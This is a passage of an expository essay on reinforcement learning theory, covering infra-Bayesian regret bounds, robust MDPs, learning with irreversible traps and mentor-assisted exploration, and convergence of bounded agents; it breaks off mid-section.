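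The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within each hypothesis. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the arm that secures it. If the agent receives at least that reward on average, it has no regret. If the reward falls short, the average outcome must conflict with the hypothesis, and the algorithm can narrow its search. It may never identify the true hypothesis, because some differences between hypotheses may never appear in the outcomes.

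Regret can be logarithmic in $N$ if there is a *gap*. There is a gap if, whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends an inferior arm, the outcomes it predicts for that arm differ from the true ones by at least a fixed distance $g$. The bound is then proportional to $\ln N / g$, apart from other factors.

The restriction to equations matters a great deal. Inequalities such as "at least this many people will take the bus" would also be natural to use, but Kosoy proves that for one simple family of them, with arms in $D$ dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With $D = 101$ the exponent is 0.98, so a million times as many rounds would reduce the resulting lower limit on average loss per round by only about a quarter.

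### From bandits to robust MDPs

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to almost any class of credal-set hypotheses, using the same benchmark. An "action" can be a complete policy for an episode, so the theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning. In the paper's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities can be a fairly good model of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it may react to its earlier actions in ways that are hard to predict, so a set of distributions describes them.

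Their upper bound depends on how well the robot predicts and on how much it can lose while its predictions are still uncertain. Suppose an estimator's predictions have a total error of at most $\beta$ over $T$ rounds and overestimate the reward by at most $\alpha$ in total, except with probability $\delta$. Then

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon} + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

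The *decision-estimation coefficient* $\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}$ is roughly the loss per round that the agent can't avoid while several hypotheses still fit its predictions to within $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the first term is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta T}$.

Appel and Kosoy build their estimator as a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which limits how much any bettor can gain. For finitely many hypotheses, this limits the total error to $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 12, however long the agent runs. The log-loss bound for Bayesian predictors is similar, but here a true hypothesis only has to contain the actual distributions.

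The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor that bets that the market overestimates the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to correct it. The pessimist profits by betting against the prediction, and its profits force the estimate down.

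The coefficient also shows which problems an agent can learn. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its regret below $T^c$ for any fixed $c < 1$. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and estimation is feasible, the paper's algorithm learns. But the upper and lower bounds on regret can be far apart. Leaving estimation error aside, if the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound only like $T^{1/2}$.

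For reinforcement learning, they use *robust MDPs*, which replace each transition distribution with a set $M(s,a)$. With discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in M(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The contraction argument from ordinary MDPs still works, because minimizing over the same set of transition probabilities can't increase the largest difference between two value functions. The transition probabilities can now change with time or with the agent's policy, as long as they stay inside fixed sets.

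Robust MDPs are much older than infra-Bayesianism, but most of the learning methods for them are designed for cases such as a robot trained in a simulator, where the engineer assumes that reality lies within some distance of the simulator. The sets are then balls centred on the simulator's probabilities, which also generate the training data. Appel and Kosoy allow sets of other shapes and have the agent learn from the real environment, with nature choosing from the sets throughout.

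A newer regret bound is $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It holds if the reward still to come in an episode can be kept to at most 1 on average. An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$ but depended less on the number of states. If both bounds use the same reward scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the newer one is smaller only after $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions.

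### What the learner has to compute

These bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. Kosoy and Pathak describe the first case with a learner that is efficient in both reward and computing time. In this case, the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and the hypotheses are linear equations. They credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$.

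Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make the problem NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and it covers many ordinary cases, such as which of several symptoms a patient reports. Finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

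| Result | Hypotheses | Regret against the guaranteed reward | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations | $\sqrt{N}$, or $\ln N$ with a gap | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear equations | $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor of $D_Z$ instead of $D_Z^2$ | Not given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust MDPs with episodes | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | Not given |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear equations, with arms and outcomes in balls | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |

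All four results still require the environment to satisfy at least one of the agent's hypotheses, so they weaken realizability instead of removing it. Adding the hypothesis that anything might happen would always meet this requirement, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so a regret bound measured against it would be useless.

### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Manish Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without states. It stores the corners of its set of affine measures, which are enough to compute every lower expectation. The update moves corners without creating new ones, so their number does not grow. With a single affine measure, the agent behaved exactly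 like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ fills the opaque box with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1-\alpha)$. The expected reward is

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1) + 1-\alpha\big] + (1-p),$$

and it rises with $p$ if $10(2\alpha - 1) > 1$, or $\alpha > 0.55$. The agent took one box above this threshold and two below it, which is the best policy in each case. A Q-learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one box.

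The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, and worst-case reasoning contributed little. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown to be pessimistic about. Any other agent that compared whole policies with the same information would make the same choice.

Another test uses two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 can change at every step. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of chances. Some of these agents pick the first arm. But as the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, because it expects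 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the other. The test therefore shows only that a bad prior can hurt a Bayesian agent.

The infra-Bayesian agent also never switches from the second arm here, even if the first keeps giving more reward. In the worst case, the first arm gives 0.7 and the second 0.4, so the agent loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. An agent that always picks the first arm can lose 0.5 per step. Worst-case regret is linear for both agents. The infra-Bayesian agent has no regret against Kosoy's benchmark, because it gets the 0.4 that it could have guaranteed.

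### The trap bandit

In the most informative experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
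|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. The trap arm then gives an average reward of $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to pulling the trap once, and the badly misinformed Bayesian typically pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

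Medians can hide rare disasters, but here those disasters don't reverse the result when most worlds are safe. A Bayesian that expects 1 per cent of worlds to be risky loses about 600 points in each risky world, which adds only about 6 to its average regret if that expectation is right. If we treat the medians as typical losses, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than this Bayesian once more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. In these tests, it never does clearly better than a Bayesian with the right prior. It protects against a wrong prior but loses roughly 40 points in every safe world.

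### Is the worst case too cautious?

A robot that takes every possibility seriously might never leave its charging dock, because something terrible could always happen outside. The trap bandit shows that this worry is real. Appel and Kosoy respond to it, but their response concerns agents that learn which of many hypotheses are true. If several hypotheses are true at once, an agent with low regret on all of them earns nearly as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

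Suppose a kitchen robot considers two hypotheses. Under the broader one, people may walk anywhere, and the robot can guarantee a reward of only 0.2 per hour. Under the narrower one, people stay out of the storeroom, and it can guarantee 0.7. If people do stay out, both hypotheses are true, and a robot with low regret will eventually average close to 0.7. It only has to be cautious about what the narrower hypothesis leaves uncertain.

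This is a good answer to the claim that worst-case agents can't take advantage of a friendly world, but it holds only if the designer has included the narrower hypothesis and the agent has time to learn. The agent in the trap bandit does not benefit, because it combines the safe and risky worlds into a single worst-case set.

Treating them as separate hypotheses would not be an easy fix, either. An optimistic learner would act as if the world were safe and pull the arm with the higher reward. In a risky world, it would need 100 pulls on average to see the first catastrophe, and by then its expected regret would be about 960. A sublinear regret bound allows this loss, which hardly matters over millions of rounds, but over 100 rounds a cautious learner would lose much less. If the catastrophe also destroyed the agent, it could not recover the loss in later rounds, so it would need a safer source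 of information, such as an adviser to whom it could delegate the choice.

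## Learning without resets when mistakes can be permanent

In the trap bandit, an agent that lost 1,000 points could still play the next round. But if one mistake can destroy the agent, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even if the agent has only two hypotheses and knows that one of them is correct.

Imagine a robot in front of two doors. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever, and the right door leads to 0 forever. In world B, it is the other way round. The two worlds look identical until the robot chooses. If it takes the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret after $T$ steps is

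$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ in world A}, \qquad p\,T \ \text{ in world B}.$$

The two losses add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. The robot therefore loses at least half a point per step on average in at least one world, and it can do no better than toss a coin. Cleverer exploration would not help, because all the useful evidence arrives after the choice.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that sublinear regret is impossible without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

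### Assuming traps away

Most regret bounds avoid the problem by making the same assumptions as the convergence proofs for SARSA and Q-learning. One is that every state is reachable from every other, as in a *communicating* MDP. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a regret bound of order $dS\sqrt{At}$ after $t$ steps, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The *diameter* $d$ is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. It is infinite if the environment contains a trap. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound after a million steps is about 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a diameter of 100 it is 2 million, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 1 million if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

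The other is restarts, which divide time into episodes. Some regret bounds don't require real restarts. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the state the agent is already in, so the lasting effects of earlier mistakes don't count as regret. Under that definition, a robot that falls down a lift shaft in its first episode has no regret afterwards, because the best policy would also start at the bottom of the shaft. Kosoy points out that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

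### Environments that forgive mistakes

Neither assumption is strictly necessary. An agent doesn't need to return to the same state if it can get back to the same level of reward. Ryabko and Hutter turned this idea into a condition called *value-stability* in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006) and developed it further in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008).

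Suppose one agent has acted optimally from the start, with expected rewards $r^*_i$. Another has spent its first $k$ steps in an arbitrary way, then learns what the environment is and switches to a suitable policy, with rewards $r_i$. The environment is value-stable if, after every possible history,

$$P\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^*_i - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i \;>\; d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon\Big] \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

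where $d(k,\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $k$, and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ have a finite sum over $n$. In other words, the second agent can catch up, apart from a loss that becomes negligible compared with the time it wasted.

A robot in an endlessly tall building illustrates the condition. It receives a reward of 1 per step on the ground floor and nothing elsewhere, and it can climb one floor per step. If a lift can always return it to the ground floor in one step, the building is value-stable. If it has to walk down at one floor per step, returning from a climb of $k$ steps takes another $k$ steps. The building is then only *recoverable*, which means an agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward after any mistake, though perhaps not quickly.

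Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts on one hypothesis while it tests others under which it could earn more reward, and the tests lose little reward because recovery is quick. If the environments are only recoverable, they prove that the average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value infinitely often, but it may drop in between.

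They also show why recovery has to be quick. In one family of environments, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. Action $b$ gives 0 at first, but in some of the environments it starts to give 2 after the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken $a$. To test for this, the agent must spend more than half of its life so far on $b$. If $b$ never gives a reward, each test brings the agent's average below one half, and the agent has to keep testing because the reward may become available only later. No policy achieves the best average in every environment in this family.

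In environments where some mistakes are permanent, a similar theorem guarantees the average reward that is still achievable after the worst possible history. This guarantee is useful if the worst mistake destroys one of a robot's two arms and the robot can still earn 0.6 per step with the other, but it is 0 if the worst mistake destroys the whole robot.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* is a simple way for a Bayesian learner to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that keeps each hypothesis for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that carry almost all the discount weight. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the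 next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of it.

They prove that the agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] \to 0.$$

The theorem requires only that the true environment belong to a countable class of hypotheses. The environment may be partially observable and may depend on the entire past. The true hypothesis always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps acting on it from time to time. The agent also tests any false hypothesis that promises more reward, and drops it when the reward does not arrive. The theorem gives no rate of convergence in such a general setting.

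The theorem holds even in environments with traps, but only because it compares the agent's value with the best policy's value from the same history. Once a robot has gone through the wrong door, even the best policy earns 0, so the difference is zero. Every policy is asymptotically optimal in the two-door problem. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

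To get sublinear regret, they need an extra condition, which they also call recoverability:

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big]\Big| \to 0.$$

The first term is the value still available at time $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally so far, and the second is the value available after any other behaviour. The difference must approach zero as $t$ grows, even for the worst behaviour. The discount weights must also be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than $t$.

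This condition can fail even when a mistake is harmless in the long run. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step at its workbench, and a wrong turn loses it ten steps of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each wrong turn loses 65 per cent of the robot's remaining value, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. This percentage is the same on day one and after a million steps, so the condition fails. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest discounting that gives later rewards more relative weight as time passes, such as $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The same wrong turn then loses about 39 per cent of the remaining value at step 100 and 0.5 per cent at step one million.

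Without recoverability, even the best discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose a robot can earn 0.5 per step forever by using its motor carefully, or overload the motor to earn 1 per step for ten steps and nothing after that. At $\gamma = 0.9$, overloading is worth about 6.5 and careful use is worth 5. Overloading is therefore the optimal discounted policy, but after the tenth step its regret relative to careful use grows by 0.5 per step forever.

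### Exploring until something breaks

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that an asymptotically optimal agent does worse than fail to avoid traps. Its main theorem concerns *strong* asymptotic optimality, which requires the difference in values to approach zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Thompson sampling does not achieve this, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a bounded horizon that does. This agent explores more often when it expects to learn more.

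Suppose a delivery robot comes to a railway crossing every day, and ignoring the barrier has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that the robot ignores the barrier a few times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that has been identical so far, but where ignoring the barrier once more would bring the highest possible reward forever. This world is computable, so the robot's guarantee has to cover it.
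3. The robot never makes that extra attempt, so it sees the same things and behaves in the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it passes up the highest possible value every day, and so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
4. The assumption must therefore be false, and the robot will ignore the barrier infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent.

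The theorem covers any event that the agent could repeatedly bring about from a situation it can recognise, with at least some fixed probability each time. With probability 1, either the event happens or it stops being accessible in this way. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose the ability to destroy itself without losing a lot of other ability too. This is often plausible, but they don't prove it. If the railway company built a bridge over the line, for example, the robot could no longer destroy itself at the crossing and would be better off.

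The argument depends more on two other assumptions. First, the real environment must not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent already receiving it would have no reason to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would try everything even without this assumption. Second, the agent must be optimal in *every* computable environment. Step 2 would fail if a designer could rule out the world with a reward behind the barrier, but that requires prior knowledge about the dangerous action, which the agent can't safely collect for itself.

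One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he fell short of asymptotic optimality, which would have required him to find out.

### What a Bayes-optimal agent gives up

A *Bayes-optimal* agent maximises expected reward under its prior, as AIXI does. It needs no recoverability condition because that expectation already accounts for the risk of falling into a trap. But it may stop exploring too early.

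In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The prior probability is 1/2 that action 1 never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying action 1 once at the start is worth at least $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If action 1 still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it never gives one rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent misses out on 0.5 reward per step forever. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider the agent's caution reasonable.

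Leike and colleagues compare a Bayes-optimal agent with Thompson sampling in a bandit problem. One arm gives a reward of 0.99, another arm among 100 candidates gives 1, and the rest give 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 1 point over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and, if it changes its hypothesis after every failure, loses about 50 points. The Bayes-optimal agent's loss exceeds 50 points only after about 5,000 rounds.

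All of this assumes a reasonable prior. Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent behave as badly as the robot that never leaves its corner. In the two-door problem, an agent that gives world A a probability of 99 per cent takes the left door. That choice is right given its prior, but if the agent is in world B, it never earns any reward.

### An adviser who avoids traps

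The two-door proof also assumes that the robot has nobody to ask. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* adds an adviser. In each round, the agent acts or lets the adviser act, then sees the outcome and any action the adviser took. If the adviser knows which world they are in, the agent can solve the problem by delegating once.

Kosoy's adviser doesn't have to be very good. It has to meet two conditions in every state:

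- It never takes an action that lowers the best reward obtainable in the long run.
- It takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

In a problem without traps, an adviser who chooses at random can meet the requirements. An agent that always delegated to the adviser would be safe but might earn very little reward, so it has to learn when it can act alone.

The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing an MDP with finitely many states and the adviser's policy. It picks a hypothesis as in Thompson sampling and considers the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the adviser has some chance of taking that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so over time it needs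 the adviser less.

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the regret in every one of these environments is less than

$$C\,\Big(N^6 \ln N \,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + |A|\big)(\tau + 1)\Big)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ measures the harm from non-fatal mistakes. Kosoy scales this regret to lie between 0 and 1, so it is a kind of average loss per step. If the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth of its value, while the typical number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

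The bound is very loose for realistic numbers. With 100 hypotheses and $C = 1$, it falls below 1 only if the horizon is longer than $10^{12}$ steps. It also again requires realizability, because one of the hypotheses must be true of both the environment and the adviser. Finally, it assumes that the adviser's policy depends only on the state and that nothing can damage or deceive the adviser. An embedded agent's actions might affect the adviser, because the adviser is part of the agent's world.

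Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, *Mentee*, for all computable environments. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prefer a mentor who demonstrates actions to one who vetoes them, because people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions that are complicated and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

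### States the agent has never seen

Kosoy's bound requires finitely many states, but a real robot rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues handle infinitely many states by letting the agent generalise. They describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume that the mentor's action in one state works almost as well in a similar one. Specifically, they assume that if two states are a distance $x$ apart, using the mentor's action for one state in the other changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most $Lx$, for some constant $L$.

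Their agent predicts the mentor's action with an ordinary learning algorithm. If it has already seen the mentor take the predicted action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

Any mistake the agent makes when acting alone therefore happens in a familiar state and adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. With one-dimensional states and a run of $10^8$ steps, the algorithm uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the total added chance of disaster is about 1 per cent. This chance is smaller over longer runs, and it needs to be, because the agent can lose the reward of every remaining step in one disaster.

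The regret and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path, so the regret includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. They believe this is the first sublinear bound for infinitely many states with irreversible transitions and no resets. But the bound becomes very weak as $n$ grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss falls to 0.01 per step after $10^8$ steps if $n = 1$, and after $10^{44}$ steps if $n = 10$. The agent also has to see the full state and measure perfectly how unfamiliar it is, which is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

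| Result | Environments | What the adviser must be like | What the learner achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | MDPs with finitely many states | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Close to the best possible reward, if the horizon is long enough |
| Cohen and colleagues | All computable environments | Follows a policy among the learner's hypotheses | At least the mentor's performance in the limit |
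| Plaut and colleagues | MDPs with infinitely many states | Follows a policy from a known class, and its actions also work in similar states | An average reward that approaches the mentor's |

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learning without a mentor in bandits where the agent can abstain and a single action can cause an unlimited loss. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve, and gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. In a bandit, however, even an action that causes a very large loss doesn't take away the agent's later choices. Abstaining also gives the agent a safe default, which the robot in front of the two doors doesn't have.

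## Guarantees for agents smaller than their world

Plaut and colleagues' agent can handle infinitely many states, but it must fully observe each state it encounters. A robot in a house cannot do that, and it doesn't have enough memory to store a value for everything that might matter.

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms. It gets a reward of 1 for each step in the warm room and 0 for each step in the cold room, where it starts. On each step it can stay or move to the other room. The best policy is to move once and then stay, which averages 1 per step in the long run. But if the robot has only one internal state, its observations can't affect what it does, and it can only choose a fixed probability of moving. If that probability is zero, it stays in the cold room forever. With any higher probability, it spends half its time in each room in the long run and averages 0.5.

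This robot can never learn the optimal policy, so comparing it with the best policy it can carry out is a fairer test than convergence to the optimum. One more bit of memory, recording whether it has already moved, would be enough for it to earn 1 per step.

### Modelling the agent as well as the world

Standard theory models the two rooms in detail but not the robot's memory. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan argue that the field concentrates on environments partly because the MDP comes with so many useful results. Without a comparable model of agents, researchers struggle even to define the difference between model-based and model-free learners. The field's basic mathematical language also mostly leaves out limited resources and embedded agency. They want a standard model of agents to complement the one for environments.

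They also object to the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would rather treat it as adaptation, which may never end. They leave open whether regret would still be a useful measure in that case.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, had already used a simple model of this kind. A *bounded agent* has a finite set of internal states, a starting state and two fixed functions:

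$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

One rule updates the agent's internal state $s$ after each action and observation, and a second rule picks the next action. This state includes everything the agent stores, such as its memories, learned parameters and step size, so learning is a change of internal state. The environment can be any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the full history and the latest action.

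### Two meanings of convergence

Watkins and Dayan's theorem that Q-learning converges does not cover bounded agents, because a finite agent cannot meet the Robbins–Monro condition, which requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. A finite agent has only finitely many step sizes to choose from. If it keeps using positive ones, the sum of their squares is infinite, and if it eventually uses only zero, the sum of the steps is finite. Abel and colleagues leave open whether some version of bounded Q-learning could still converge in the classical sense, and they propose two other definitions of convergence.

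The first concerns behaviour. An agent's *minimal size* at time $t$ is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce everything it might do from then on. The agent has converged when this number can't fall any further. Suppose an agent with nothing to observe alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats the last one forever. Its minimal size is 10 at first, because it has to count the steps, and 1 once it starts repeating.

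Abel and colleagues prove that the minimal size never increases, so it has a limit, called the *limiting size*. In a bandit problem, an agent that settles on one way of choosing arms has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a policy based only on the current state has a limiting size of at most the number of states.

A sequence of positive whole numbers that never increases must eventually stop changing. Every bounded agent therefore converges in this sense, in every environment, even if its Q-table fluctuates forever. The useful information is the limiting size and when the agent reaches it.

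The second definition concerns performance. It compares the agent's prospects at two times when its internal state is the same:

$$\delta_t = \sup_{h,\,h'} \big|\,v(h) - v(hh')\,\big|.$$

Here $h$ is a possible history of at least $t$ steps, and $h'$ is a continuation that brings the agent back to the same internal state. The performance $v$ can be the next reward, the discounted sum of future rewards or their long-run average. The *distortion* $\delta_t$ never increases either, and the agent's performance has converged once $\delta_t$ stops falling. If the limit of $\delta_t$ is zero, performance eventually changes only when the internal state does.

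In an MDP, an agent whose internal state always records the latest observation has zero distortion from the start, because the same internal state and the same world state lead to the same future. This holds even for an untrained Q-learner. The learner may still improve a great deal, but only by changing its Q-table, which is part of its internal state. An agent can therefore have zero distortion while it is still learning.

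Distortion can also stay positive forever. Abel and colleagues prove this with a Q-learner that keeps one set of values for two world states, much like the robot that cannot tell its rooms apart.

The table compares four robots. The third drives along an endless road on which stretches of 1,000 gravel tiles alternate with stretches of 1,000 smooth ones. It has one wheel setting for each surface, gets a reward of 1 when the setting suits the tile and 0 otherwise, and switches settings after every failure.

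| Robot | Average reward | Limiting size | Limiting distortion, next reward | Limiting distortion, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in, goes to the warm one and stays | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has one internal state and moves half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its wheel setting after each failure | 0.999 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drives into a canal and shuts down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

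The best robot and the one in the canal have the same limiting size and the same limiting distortion. These definitions describe convergence without referring to the environment's states, but unlike the classical theorem, they don't guarantee that the final policy is good.

### Learning that never stops

The robot on the road does best if it keeps changing its wheel setting. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) generalise this idea in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a *basis*, a set of simple agents such as all the fixed policies that a particular neural network can represent. A learning rule picks one member after each history, so a learner is an agent that switches between members. They prove that any agent in any environment can be described this way using infinitely many bases that do not include the agent itself.

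Relative to a given basis, an agent never stops learning if there is no possible history after which it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best agents never stop learning.

Suppose the road robot's basis has two members, one for each fixed wheel setting. Keeping either setting forever earns 0.5 on average, while switching after failures earns 0.999. A robot that could count to 1,000 would earn nearly 1, but it would also have to keep switching. The problem is therefore continual for this basis.

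However, whether the robot counts as learning depends on the choice of basis. If the designer adds the rule "switch after a failure" to the basis, the robot has matched a single member from its first step, so it no longer counts as learning. It has also converged from the start under the behavioural definition, with a limiting size of 2. The two definitions, which come from papers by the same six researchers, are compatible, but "converged" and "stopped learning" no longer mean the same thing.

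Other researchers want to replace more of the standard theory. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four of its foundations conflict with the goals of continual learning: MDPs, optimal policies, expected total reward and episodic benchmarks. They think these are hard to replace one at a time because each supports the others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends adaptation without drawing on the long history of evolutionary algorithms.

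### A regret bound without environment states

Regret can still be useful for a small agent. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves a regret bound for environments where the next observation may depend on the entire history. The bound doesn't assume an MDP or restarts. The agent uses a fixed rule, supplied by the designer, to compress its history into one of $S$ *aleatoric states*, which are summaries of its current situation. It runs a form of Q-learning on these summaries, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its planning horizon grows in proportion to $t^{1/5}$.

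The bound depends on two properties of the summaries:

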